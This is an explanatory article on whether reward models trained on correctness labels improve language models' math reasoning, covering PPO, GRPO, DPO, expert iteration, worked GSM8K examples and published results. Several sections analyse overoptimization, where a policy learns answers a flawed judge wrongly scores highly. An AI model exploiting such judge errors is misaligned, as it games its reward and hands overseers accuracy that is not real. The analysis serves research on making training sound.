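# Can a reward model trained on correctness labels improve a language model's reasoning?

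## What does it mean to train a language model on correctness labels through a reward model?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token according to a set of probabilities. Training it on correctness labels through a reward model changes those probabilities in two stages. First, people or programs label some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score unlabeled answers. Then the language model trains on the scores. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

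The method is similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a better-known method that developers have used on chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, the reward model learns from human judgements, usually comparisons between two answers. The two methods work in mostly the same way, and the terms are used loosely. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the name RLHF even where the reward model learns partly from correctness labels. The methods differ in what labellers are asked to judge. A correctness label records whether an answer, or a step in it, is right, while a preference label records which of two answers a person or model likes better, and both answers may be wrong.

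### One problem, from samples to update

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) assembled GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and used it to train reward models, which they called verifiers. One of the problems asks how much food a kennel with three German Shepherds and two Bulldogs needs for a week, if each Shepherd eats 5 kilograms a day and each Bulldog eats 3. The dogs eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day, so the answer is 147 kilograms.

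The policy draws its tokens at random, so it writes a different solution each time it tries. Suppose it tries four times:

- Solution A finds 21 kilograms a day, multiplies by 7 and answers 147.
- Solution B finds what one Shepherd eats in a week (35) and what one Bulldog eats (21), adds the two and answers 56.
- Solution C also gives the Shepherds 35, multiplies the number of Bulldogs by 7 to get 14, and answers 49.
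- Solution D multiplies 3 Shepherds by 7 days, calls the result 21 kilograms, multiplies by 7 again "because a week has seven days" and answers 147.

The first three solutions are based on ones that Cobbe and colleagues published from their own models. D is made up, but it illustrates a problem they warn about, where a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

A program then labels each solution by comparing its final number with 147, without checking the working. A and D get a 1, and B and C get a 0. Cobbe and colleagues labelled 100 sampled solutions to every training problem this way.

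The reward model is usually a language model with a small added part that outputs a number. Given a problem and one solution, it estimates the probability that the solution is right. Training compares this estimate with the label and adjusts the model's weights to bring the estimate closer to the label. The known answer, 147, is never included in the input, so that after training on enough problems the model can score solutions without being given the answer. A reward computed without access to the known solution is called a reference-free reward. Some reward models, called generative reward models, write out an assessment in words before giving a verdict or score.

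In the last stage, the policy generates new solutions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring solutions more probable and those of low-scoring solutions less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier only to pick the highest-scoring of 100 solutions to each test problem, and did not train the policy on its scores.

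### Two kinds of label, two losses

Training works by making a number, the loss, smaller. For correctness labels the natural loss is cross-entropy. Write p for the probability that the reward model gives to "this answer is right", and z for the label, 1 or 0:

loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

One of the two terms is always zero. If the answer is right, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The loss is therefore largest for confident mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between p and z instead, and reported that switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect.

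Preference labels call for something else, since a comparison assigns no value to either answer alone. The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring the first answer to the second depends on the gap between their scores:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

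Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 2 gives the higher-scored answer an 88% chance of being preferred. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the preferred answer and l the other. One reward model can learn from both losses. Hou and colleagues trained theirs with cross-entropy on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and with the pairwise loss on preference data.

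Correctness labels are easy to convert into pairs by matching a right answer with a wrong answer to the same problem and marking the right one as better. The four kennel solutions yield four pairs: A over B, A over C, D over B and D over C. The conversion loses some information because answers with the same label, such as A and D or B and C, can't be paired. A problem whose samples are all right or all wrong therefore yields no pairs.

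A preference alone can't be converted back into a correctness label. Suppose a labeller prefers B to C because B at least uses both dogs' rations. The judgement is reasonable, but both answers are wrong, and in the data "B over C" has the same form as "A over B". The Bradley-Terry formula also uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same preferences as scores of −1 and −3. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. No fixed score therefore separates right answers from wrong ones. Recovering a correctness label from a preference would take outside knowledge, for instance that exactly one of the two answers is right and that the labeller can tell which.

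### Labels on answers and labels on steps

An outcome reward model is trained on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model is trained on whether each reasoning step is correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built both kinds to make a prediction after every step. For the outcome model, they labeled every step of a solution by whether the whole solution reached the known answer. For the process model, human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the language model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect.

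On the kennel problem, outcome labels and step labels disagree about D and parts of B. Outcome labels mark every line of D correct, but an annotator labeling steps would mark the first line wrong, because 3 × 7 counts days of dog-keeping rather than a weight of food. Outcome labels mark all three lines of B wrong, although the first two are true of a single dog and still usable, and the mistake comes with the addition. An outcome reward model therefore estimates the chance that a solution will end at the right answer, while a process reward model estimates the chance that it contains no mistake so far. Step labels don't have to come from people. Hou and colleagues generated theirs by having a model write continuations from the intermediate steps. Whether step labels are worth the effort of producing them is an empirical question.

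### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, most methods pursue some form of the same goal:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score r of the answers y that the policy π writes to problems x. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when training has changed nothing. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 (using natural logarithms), for an answer that training has made ten times as likely, so the answer's score has to be high enough to offset that.

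The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, where the reward model is more reliable. The reward model learned from answers roughly like those the starting model writes, and Rafailov and colleagues give as the first reason for the penalty that its scores are accurate only near such answers. Without the penalty, the policy may find answers that score well but are wrong. Training or selection that keeps raising the reward model's score while true accuracy stalls or falls is called overoptimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Because the objective uses the reward model's scores and not correctness itself, its effect on accuracy depends on how closely those scores match the truth.

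### Four ways to pursue it

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In language-model training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. The expected result comes from a value function, another network trained alongside the policy. PPO then divides each token's new probability by its probability when it was sampled. Raising this ratio improves the training objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative, but only within a band, typically 20% either way. For example, if a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.40 when sampled, raising its probability above 0.48 brings no further improvement.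 This clipping discourages the policy from moving far from the version that sampled the answers, whereas the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model. The KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward token by token.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes PPO's value function, which is often another network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same problem from the policy and computes each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. Some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the KL penalty.

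In expert iteration, the policy writes many answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and the policy trains to imitate them, just as it would imitate solutions written by people. Then the round repeats. Uesato and colleagues tried several filters, each choosing from 96 samples. One kept solutions with the right final answer. Another kept the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest. In a third, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each next step, a process reward model chose one, and the policy continued from there. Expert iteration has no explicit KL penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started from. But in the runs that began from a fine-tuned model, Uesato and colleagues restarted each round of imitation from that model's weights, which presumably also limits how far the policy moves from it.

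Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Read backwards, this says that any policy implies a score for every answer, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only such differences. So the pairwise loss can apply to the policy directly:

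loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Each DPO update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO takes less compute than PPO because it needs neither fresh samples nor a value function, but it learns only from pairs written in advance, which may limit what it explores.

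### A GRPO update on the four solutions

Suppose an outcome reward model gives the kennel solutions the illustrative scores in the table below. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.316, so A's advantage is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.316, or about +1.26. The two right-hand columns show the same calculation with scores from an answer checker, a program that compares the final number with 147 and has no learned components.

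| Solution | Final answer | Reward-model score | Advantage | Checker's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 147 | 0.9 | +1.26 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 147 | 0.7 | +0.63 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 56 | 0.3 | −0.63 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 49 | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0 | −1 |

Every token in A, from the routine words to the decisive multiplication, receives the same +1.26, and every token in C receives −1.26. The update makes A's tokens more likely after this problem and C's less likely, with D and B moving half as far under the learned score. The *DeepSeekMath* run took only one such step before it drew new samples. At that step the ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect; it matters when an implementation takes several steps on the same batch. With a process reward model, the algorithm normalizes the step scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of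 the normalized scores for the current step and those after it.

In this example, the learned score separates A from D, which the checker cannot do, but this is a result of the numbers chosen. D is marked as correct in the labels above, so a reward model trained on them may well score D as high as A.

Dividing by the standard deviation also increases advantages on questions where the policy's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If a checker passes 32 of them, each right answer has an advantage of +1; if it passes only one, that answer has an advantage of about +7.9. If it passes all 64 or none, every advantage is zero because every score equals the average, so the scores provide no training signal for that question.

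### Four procedures under similar names

Choosing among answers with a reward model does not change the policy. The basic form, best-of-N, samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For the kennel problem, best-of-4 returns solution A. Uesato and colleagues preferred a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer. Here the total is 1.6 for 147, 0.3 for 56 and 0.1 for 49, so the method returns the highest-scoring solution that ends in 147. Both methods require N samples and N scorings for every question.

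Training against a reward model moves that computation to training. Afterwards, the policy answers without the reward model, and one sample is enough. The risk also changes, because the policy now adapts to the reward model's scores, including any errors in them.

Training against an answer checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It skips the reward model, but it needs a known solution or a set of tests for every training problem. The same algorithm, GRPO, can use either kind of reward, so its name alone doesn't identify which one was used. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO with a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, which was trained on labels that a rule assigned by checking final answers.

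Training on human preferences uses different labels from training on correctness, but the rest of the method can be the same. PPO can be used for human preferences as readily as for correctness, provided that a reward model has learned the preferences from comparisons. DPO can also be used with correctness labels. *DeepSeekMath* lists a version in which a rule picks the better and worse answers by their correctness, so results from such a run are evidence about training on correctness labels.

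Studies that train a policy against a reward model often also use that reward model at test time to choose among the policy's samples, so the resulting accuracy reflects both training and selection. Uesato and colleagues help separate these effects because they report results for selection, training on final answers, and training against a reward model, all from the same base model.

### Measures of success

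The most common measure is pass@1, the share of problems that the policy solves in one attempt. Some papers use a single answer generated with the randomness turned off, and others average over several random ones. Pass@k, which Cobbe and colleagues call test@N, is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It can be much higher than pass@1. A policy with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Best-of-100 still has to pick a correct answer from the 100, so its score cannot exceed pass@100 on the same samples.

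Both measures depend only on the final answer, whereas trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose written reasoning contains a mistake. Uesato and colleagues estimated it with human annotators and deliberately left out solutions with wrong final answers, because a simple check already catches those. In the kennel example, this excludes B and C. The other two solutions reach 147, but one of them uses nonsensical reasoning, so the trace error is 50%.

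## Why could a learned judge make the model it judges more accurate?

The usual explanation is that the policy already writes correct answers some of the time, and a judge (here, any source of scores for answers, whether a reward model or an answer checker) only has to score those answers higher than wrong ones, without solving the problem itself. Training then shifts probability towards the higher-scoring answers. This would explain how a reward model can help even though it often starts as a copy of the policy and learns from labels on the policy's own answers. How far accuracy rises depends on the strength of the KL penalty, the judge's error rates and whether its errors repeat.

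### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL-penalized objective has the exact solution that DPO starts from, and the proof is short. For a single problem, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

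E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, which is called exponential tilting. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof and credits the result to a 2018 paper by Levine. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula further back, to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s.

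*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting probabilities as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The formula is the same whether r comes from human preferences or from correctness. The figures below describe the exact optimum, which PPO and GRPO only approximate, so a real training run may fall short of them.

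### A problem that the policy solves 30% of the time

Suppose the policy solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, β is 0.5, and a perfect judge gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. The weight of a correct answer is exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, and the weight of a wrong answer is exp(0), or 1. Accuracy becomes

(0.3 × 7.39) / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.76

Now take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and suppose that its errors are fixed to particular answers. This is how an ordinary reward model behaves, because it computes the score from the text and gives the same text the same score every time. Of the starting policy's answers, 27% are correct and accepted, 3% correct and rejected, 14% wrong and accepted, and 56% wrong and rejected. Both accepted groups gain the factor of 7.39:

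(0.27 × 7.39 + 0.03) / (0.41 × 7.39 + 0.59) = 0.56

Weakening the penalty doesn't help much. As β approaches zero, nearly all of the model's answers are ones the judge accepts, and accuracy approaches 0.27/0.41, or 66%. This is the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) on the starting model's samples. The objective rewards all accepted answers equally, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers among them stays the same.

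The result is different if the errors are fresh random noise on each call, as they might be for a generative reward model that samples its written assessment. The objective averages over scores, so only each answer's average score matters, which is 0.9 for any correct answer and 0.2 for any wrong one. The odds of a correct answer are multiplied by exp(0.7/0.5), or 4.06, and accuracy reaches 63%. As β approaches zero, this factor grows without limit and accuracy tends to 100%, because every correct answer has a higher average score than every wrong one.

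Write t for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f for the share of wrong ones. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

- exp((t − f)/β) if the errors are random;
- [1 + t(exp(1/β) − 1)] / [1 + f(exp(1/β) − 1)] if they are fixed.

Both factors are greater than 1 exactly when t is greater than f. Even a judge that accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones helps, but with random errors and β = 0.5 it raises accuracy only from 30% to 32%.

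Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition by a different method. They model GRPO's average update step by step, with random errors and no KL penalty. In their model, accuracy climbs to 100% when t exceeds f and falls to zero when f exceeds t, and the size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. In their Python programming experiments, with errors added on purpose, whether accuracy rose or fell also depended on whether t exceeded f.

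Real judges' errors tend to repeat. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. It concludes that the effect on training depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model being trained can learn to produce the answers the judge wrongly accepts.

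Some errors fall between these cases because they repeat for a given answer but follow no pattern across problems. The calculation above, which treats each problem separately, finds that such errors cap accuracy at 66%. A real policy uses the same weights for thousands of problems, and rewarding a wrong answer to one problem should affect its answers to others only if the problems have something in common. The cap is therefore probably too low for errors without a pattern. It could be too high for a judge that accepts anything in a certain format, because the policy can learn that format once and use it on every problem.

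### A wrong answer at the top of the scale

A judge that only accepts or rejects can't push accuracy below its starting point as long as t exceeds f, but graded scores have no such guarantee. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to correct answers and 0.2 to nearly all wrong ones, but 1.0 to one kind of wrong answer that the policy writes 1% of the time. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, this judge scores the correct one higher almost 99% of the time. The table compares it with the judges above.

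| β | Perfect judge | Fixed errors | Random errors | Graded judge, wrong answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 66% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 66% | 100% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 66% | 100% | 0.1% |

The graded judge appears to work very well when the penalty is moderate. A very weak penalty leads to the simplest form of overoptimization, in which tilting puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, here the odd wrong one.

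*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that reweighting raises accuracy whenever the weights are positively correlated with correctness. This condition covers every column. The graded judge's scores are positively correlated with correctness throughout, but its weights, exp(score/β), lose that correlation as β shrinks because a few top-scored answers come to dominate them. So as training favors high scores more strongly, the judge's average accuracy matters less and its accuracy on its highest-scored answers matters more.

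### Selection with the same judge

Best-of-N can produce the same gain without any training. With a perfect judge, it succeeds if at least one sample is correct, so four samples give 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. For this problem, best-of-4 with ties broken at random gives practically the same probabilities as the tilted policy at β = 0.5, but the two differ on other problems. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39 whatever the starting solve rate, which raises a 1% solve rate to 7% and a 70% rate to 95%, while best-of-4 raises them to 4% and 99%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared selection with tilting for learned preference scores and found that true reward grew with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model in the same way under both methods.

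For a judge that makes mistakes, Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted. If the system submits a random accepted answer, and fails when there is none, its success rate is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is 0.27 and s is 0.41, so four samples give 58% and unlimited samples give 66%, the same ceiling as before. In selection, however, the judge's random errors also contribute to the ceiling if it scores each answer only once, because they aren't averaged over many calls as they are in training.

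Scoring every answer several times and taking a majority vote lets errors average out again when they are independent, but changes nothing when each error repeats exactly. Iyengar shows that voting can even lower the ceiling, which happens when it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones, and reports that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

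If the system instead submits the highest-scoring answer, then as N grows, its accuracy approaches the fraction of answers scored near the top of the judge's range that are correct. This is the selection version of the graded judge's collapse. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild form of it when accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then started to fall.

### Is checking easier than solving?

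These gains all require t to exceed f, so a reward model has to learn to recognize correct answers that the policy can't reliably write. Cobbe and colleagues justified their verifiers partly by saying that checking is generally simpler than solving. This is plainly true for some problems, such as factoring a large number, where finding the factors is hard but multiplying them to check is easy. It is less clear that checking is simpler for school word problems. To reject kennel solution D, a judge has to notice that its first multiplication makes no sense, and anyone who can see that has done much of the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

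There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a reward model helps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information than the labels it learned from, and that sampling new answers from the policy creates no new labels. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then training against a learned reward model produces the same policy as training on the labels directly.

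A learned judge helped in an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, who used human preferences to train models to summarize text. One version trained directly on the original preference pairs. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same data, and used the top and bottom ones as new training pairs. Both versions used DPO, so a difference in algorithm couldn't explain the results. The version trained on the new pairs won more comparisons when GPT-4o evaluated the summaries, and its advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they reduced the amount of training data.

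Swamy and colleagues argue that a good reward function can be simpler than a good policy, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Training against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward function. Two tests fit this explanation. When the model wrote two-word summaries, so that writing was hardly more complex than judging, the advantage shrank to about one point. It vanished when the score was word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L), which a reward model can only predict if it has in effect learned the reference. The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data. The experiments covered summaries and preferences. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to correctness labels, but they didn't test it on mathematics.

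Song and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics, for models that judge their own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy after reweighting the answers by the judge's scores, minus the accuracy before. In the worked problem, the gap is 46 points for the perfect judge and 26 for the one with fixed errors. In their experiments, each model wrote 128 answers per problem and assessed each one. Song and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed a filter with that of all the answers.

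On GSM8K and the harder MATH set, the gap was zero or negative for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B with nearly every assessment prompt, even though these models solved a fair number of problems. With some prompts, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's solutions, the gap was larger if the judge was stronger and smaller if the model writing the solutions was stronger. None of these judges had been trained on correctness labels, so the results suggest that the labels have to supply some of the ability to judge solutions, particularly for small models. They don't establish a limit on what a trained reward model can do.

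Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on correctness labels and found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly, though the result could also mean that checking solutions is simpler than generating them. Coarse heuristics may be good enough to choose among 100 samples from a fixed policy, but they are risky as a training reward.

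The judge's error rates can also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without access to the known solutions went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing them got stronger. If a judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones, and its errors stayed the same, the policy in the worked problem could reach at most 32% accuracy.

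### Does the policy ever write a correct answer?

Tilting multiplies probabilities, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some probability, but a tiny probability is little better than zero. At β = 0.5, even a perfect judge can only raise a one-in-a-million solve rate to about seven in a million.

The samples drawn during training limit improvement even more. In Rad and colleagues' model, training with a perfect judge initially raises accuracy about 100 times more slowly on a problem with a 1% solve rate than on one with a 30% rate, and it never raises accuracy on a problem the policy can't solve at all.

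Average accuracy doesn't show how common such problems are. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 test problems. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have few correct solutions to select for those 44.

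Fine-tuning can make this worse by narrowing the range of answers. Cobbe and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) peaked within the first few passes over the training data and then fell, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They therefore fine-tuned for only two passes before sampling solutions for their verifier.

Training on problems that the policy sometimes solves might still help it with problems it never solves, an effect that a calculation for one problem can't capture. Song and colleagues thought that mastering easier tasks could conceivably improve performance on harder ones, but did not see this in their experiments.

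### Do the scores differ enough to learn from?

A judge can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still barely improve accuracy if its scores are too close together. Suppose it gives 0.51 to correct answers and 0.50 to wrong ones. At β = 0.5, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by exp(0.02), and accuracy in the worked problem rises from 30% to 30.4%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that close scores also slow training. They measure closeness by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to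 both the true reward and the learned score, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general chat prompts, using a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. One of their reward models ranked every pair of answers correctly, but they had deliberately made its scores close together, so its variance was only 0.111. It raised true reward more slowly than less accurate models, including one that ranked just 66% of pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

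Those correlations come from short training runs with a handful of reward models, one of them built to illustrate the effect. With longer training, true reward under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could fall. Accuracy still matters, but ranking accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Variance also depends on the policy, since the same reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one policy to the next. For best-of-N, by contrast, a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

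GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels the effect of shrinking all the score differences by the same factor, so 0.51 and 0.50 would work as well as 1 and 0. The division can't create a difference when all the scores are identical. With a perfect 0/1 judge and eight samples per problem, all eight scores are the same about 6% of the time if the policy solves the problem in 30% of attempts, and 92% of the time if it solves it in 1%.

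On hard problems, a learned score could have an advantage over an answer checker because it can rank one failed attempt above another. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a reward model partly for this purpose, with a score for how far a solution gets before its first mistake. But a judge is also likely to be least reliable on hard problems. On the training problems that their policy mostly failed, the reward model's average predicted chance of a correct answer was 28%, while the true figure was 17%.

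## Do models trained against correctness-based reward models solve more problems?

In most published experiments, models trained against correctness-based reward models solve moderately more problems. When language models already trained on worked solutions were then trained against such a reward model, their single-attempt accuracy rose by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, though the gain was close to zero on one benchmark. Using the reward model to choose among many answers often raises accuracy more, and the best-known results combine the two methods.

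### Selection alone, on grade-school problems

The first experiments came from Cobbe and colleagues, who wanted an alternative to ever larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K and extrapolated the trend in accuracy against model size. If the trend held, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had.

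Their verifier raised accuracy with fewer resources. It learned from the final-answer labels on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem, and it estimated the chance of success after every token, not just at the end. This harder task slowed learning at first but improved accuracy later, perhaps because it made the verifier rely more on the reasoning instead of memorizing answers.

At test time, a policy with 6 billion parameters (6B) wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a 6B verifier chose one. This pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model that wrote a single solution, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the pair used more computation per problem. Writing and scoring 100 solutions takes 200 passes through a 6B model, roughly seven times the computation of one solution from the 175B model.

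The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because it learned the correct answers to the training problems faster than it learned to recognize sound reasoning. Sampling more solutions per problem might not fix this, because all the correct solutions to a problem share one answer. Three years later, Hou and colleagues separately varied the number of mathematics questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions to each, up to 40. For the same total number of labelled solutions, reward models trained on more questions chose better answers than those trained on more solutions per question.

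The policy never trained on the verifier's scores, so without the verifier it solves no more problems than before. The experiment does show that final-answer labels can teach a model to recognize correct solutions to problems it hasn't seen, and a reward model used for training also needs this ability. Cobbe and colleagues kept the policy and the verifier separate to limit the policy's training and prevent overfitting.

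### Adding training to selection

A year later, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70B model on the same dataset, GSM8K, split into 7,118 training problems, 256 for validation and 1,319 for testing. They first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's worked solutions for about two passes, then trained an outcome reward model on 96 solutions sampled from the fine-tuned model for each training problem. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to imitate the solutions that the reward model scored highest, repeating this process, called expert iteration, for up to five rounds.

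They compared three ways of answering at test time. In the first, the policy writes one solution with the randomness turned off (greedy decoding). The second takes the most common final answer among 96 of the policy's solutions, which needs no reward model. The third also uses 96 solutions, but weights each one's vote for its final answer by the reward model's score. The table gives the share of test problems answered wrongly.

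| Policy | One greedy answer | Majority vote of 96 | Reward-weighted vote of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| The same, then trained against the reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Prompted with five examples | 54.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| The same, then trained against the reward model | 31.5% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

Uesato and colleagues report 14.8% for the fine-tuned policy with an outcome reward model in their main results, but 14.1% in the table that compares ways of answering. The 14.8% is probably correct, because 14.1% matches their result for a process reward model.

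### How much of the gain is training?

In the main result, training and selection together reduce the error from 22.3% to 12.7%. Training accounts for between about a fifth and almost half of that 9.6-point drop, depending on which change is counted first. If selection is counted first, it accounts for 7.5 points and training for the other 2.1. If training is counted first, it lowers the majority-vote error by 4.5 points, from 22.3% to 17.8%, and selection accounts for the other 5.1.

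The gains from training against a reward model and from using it to select an answer overlap because both rely on the same reward model. If the untrained policy gets a problem right in 20 of its 96 attempts, a good reward model can already pick out one of the 20. Training that raises the count to 50 doesn't change whether the selected answer is correct, but it makes a single attempt much more likely to be correct. For a single greedy answer, training lowered the error by 9.9 points.

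The value of training the policy thus depends on how the model will be used. If a system can generate and score 96 attempts per question, it gets most of the benefit without training the policy. A system that answers only once can't use selection, so its whole gain is the ten points from training. Even so, the trained policy's single answer was wrong more often (31.2%) than a plain majority vote by the untrained policy (22.3%).

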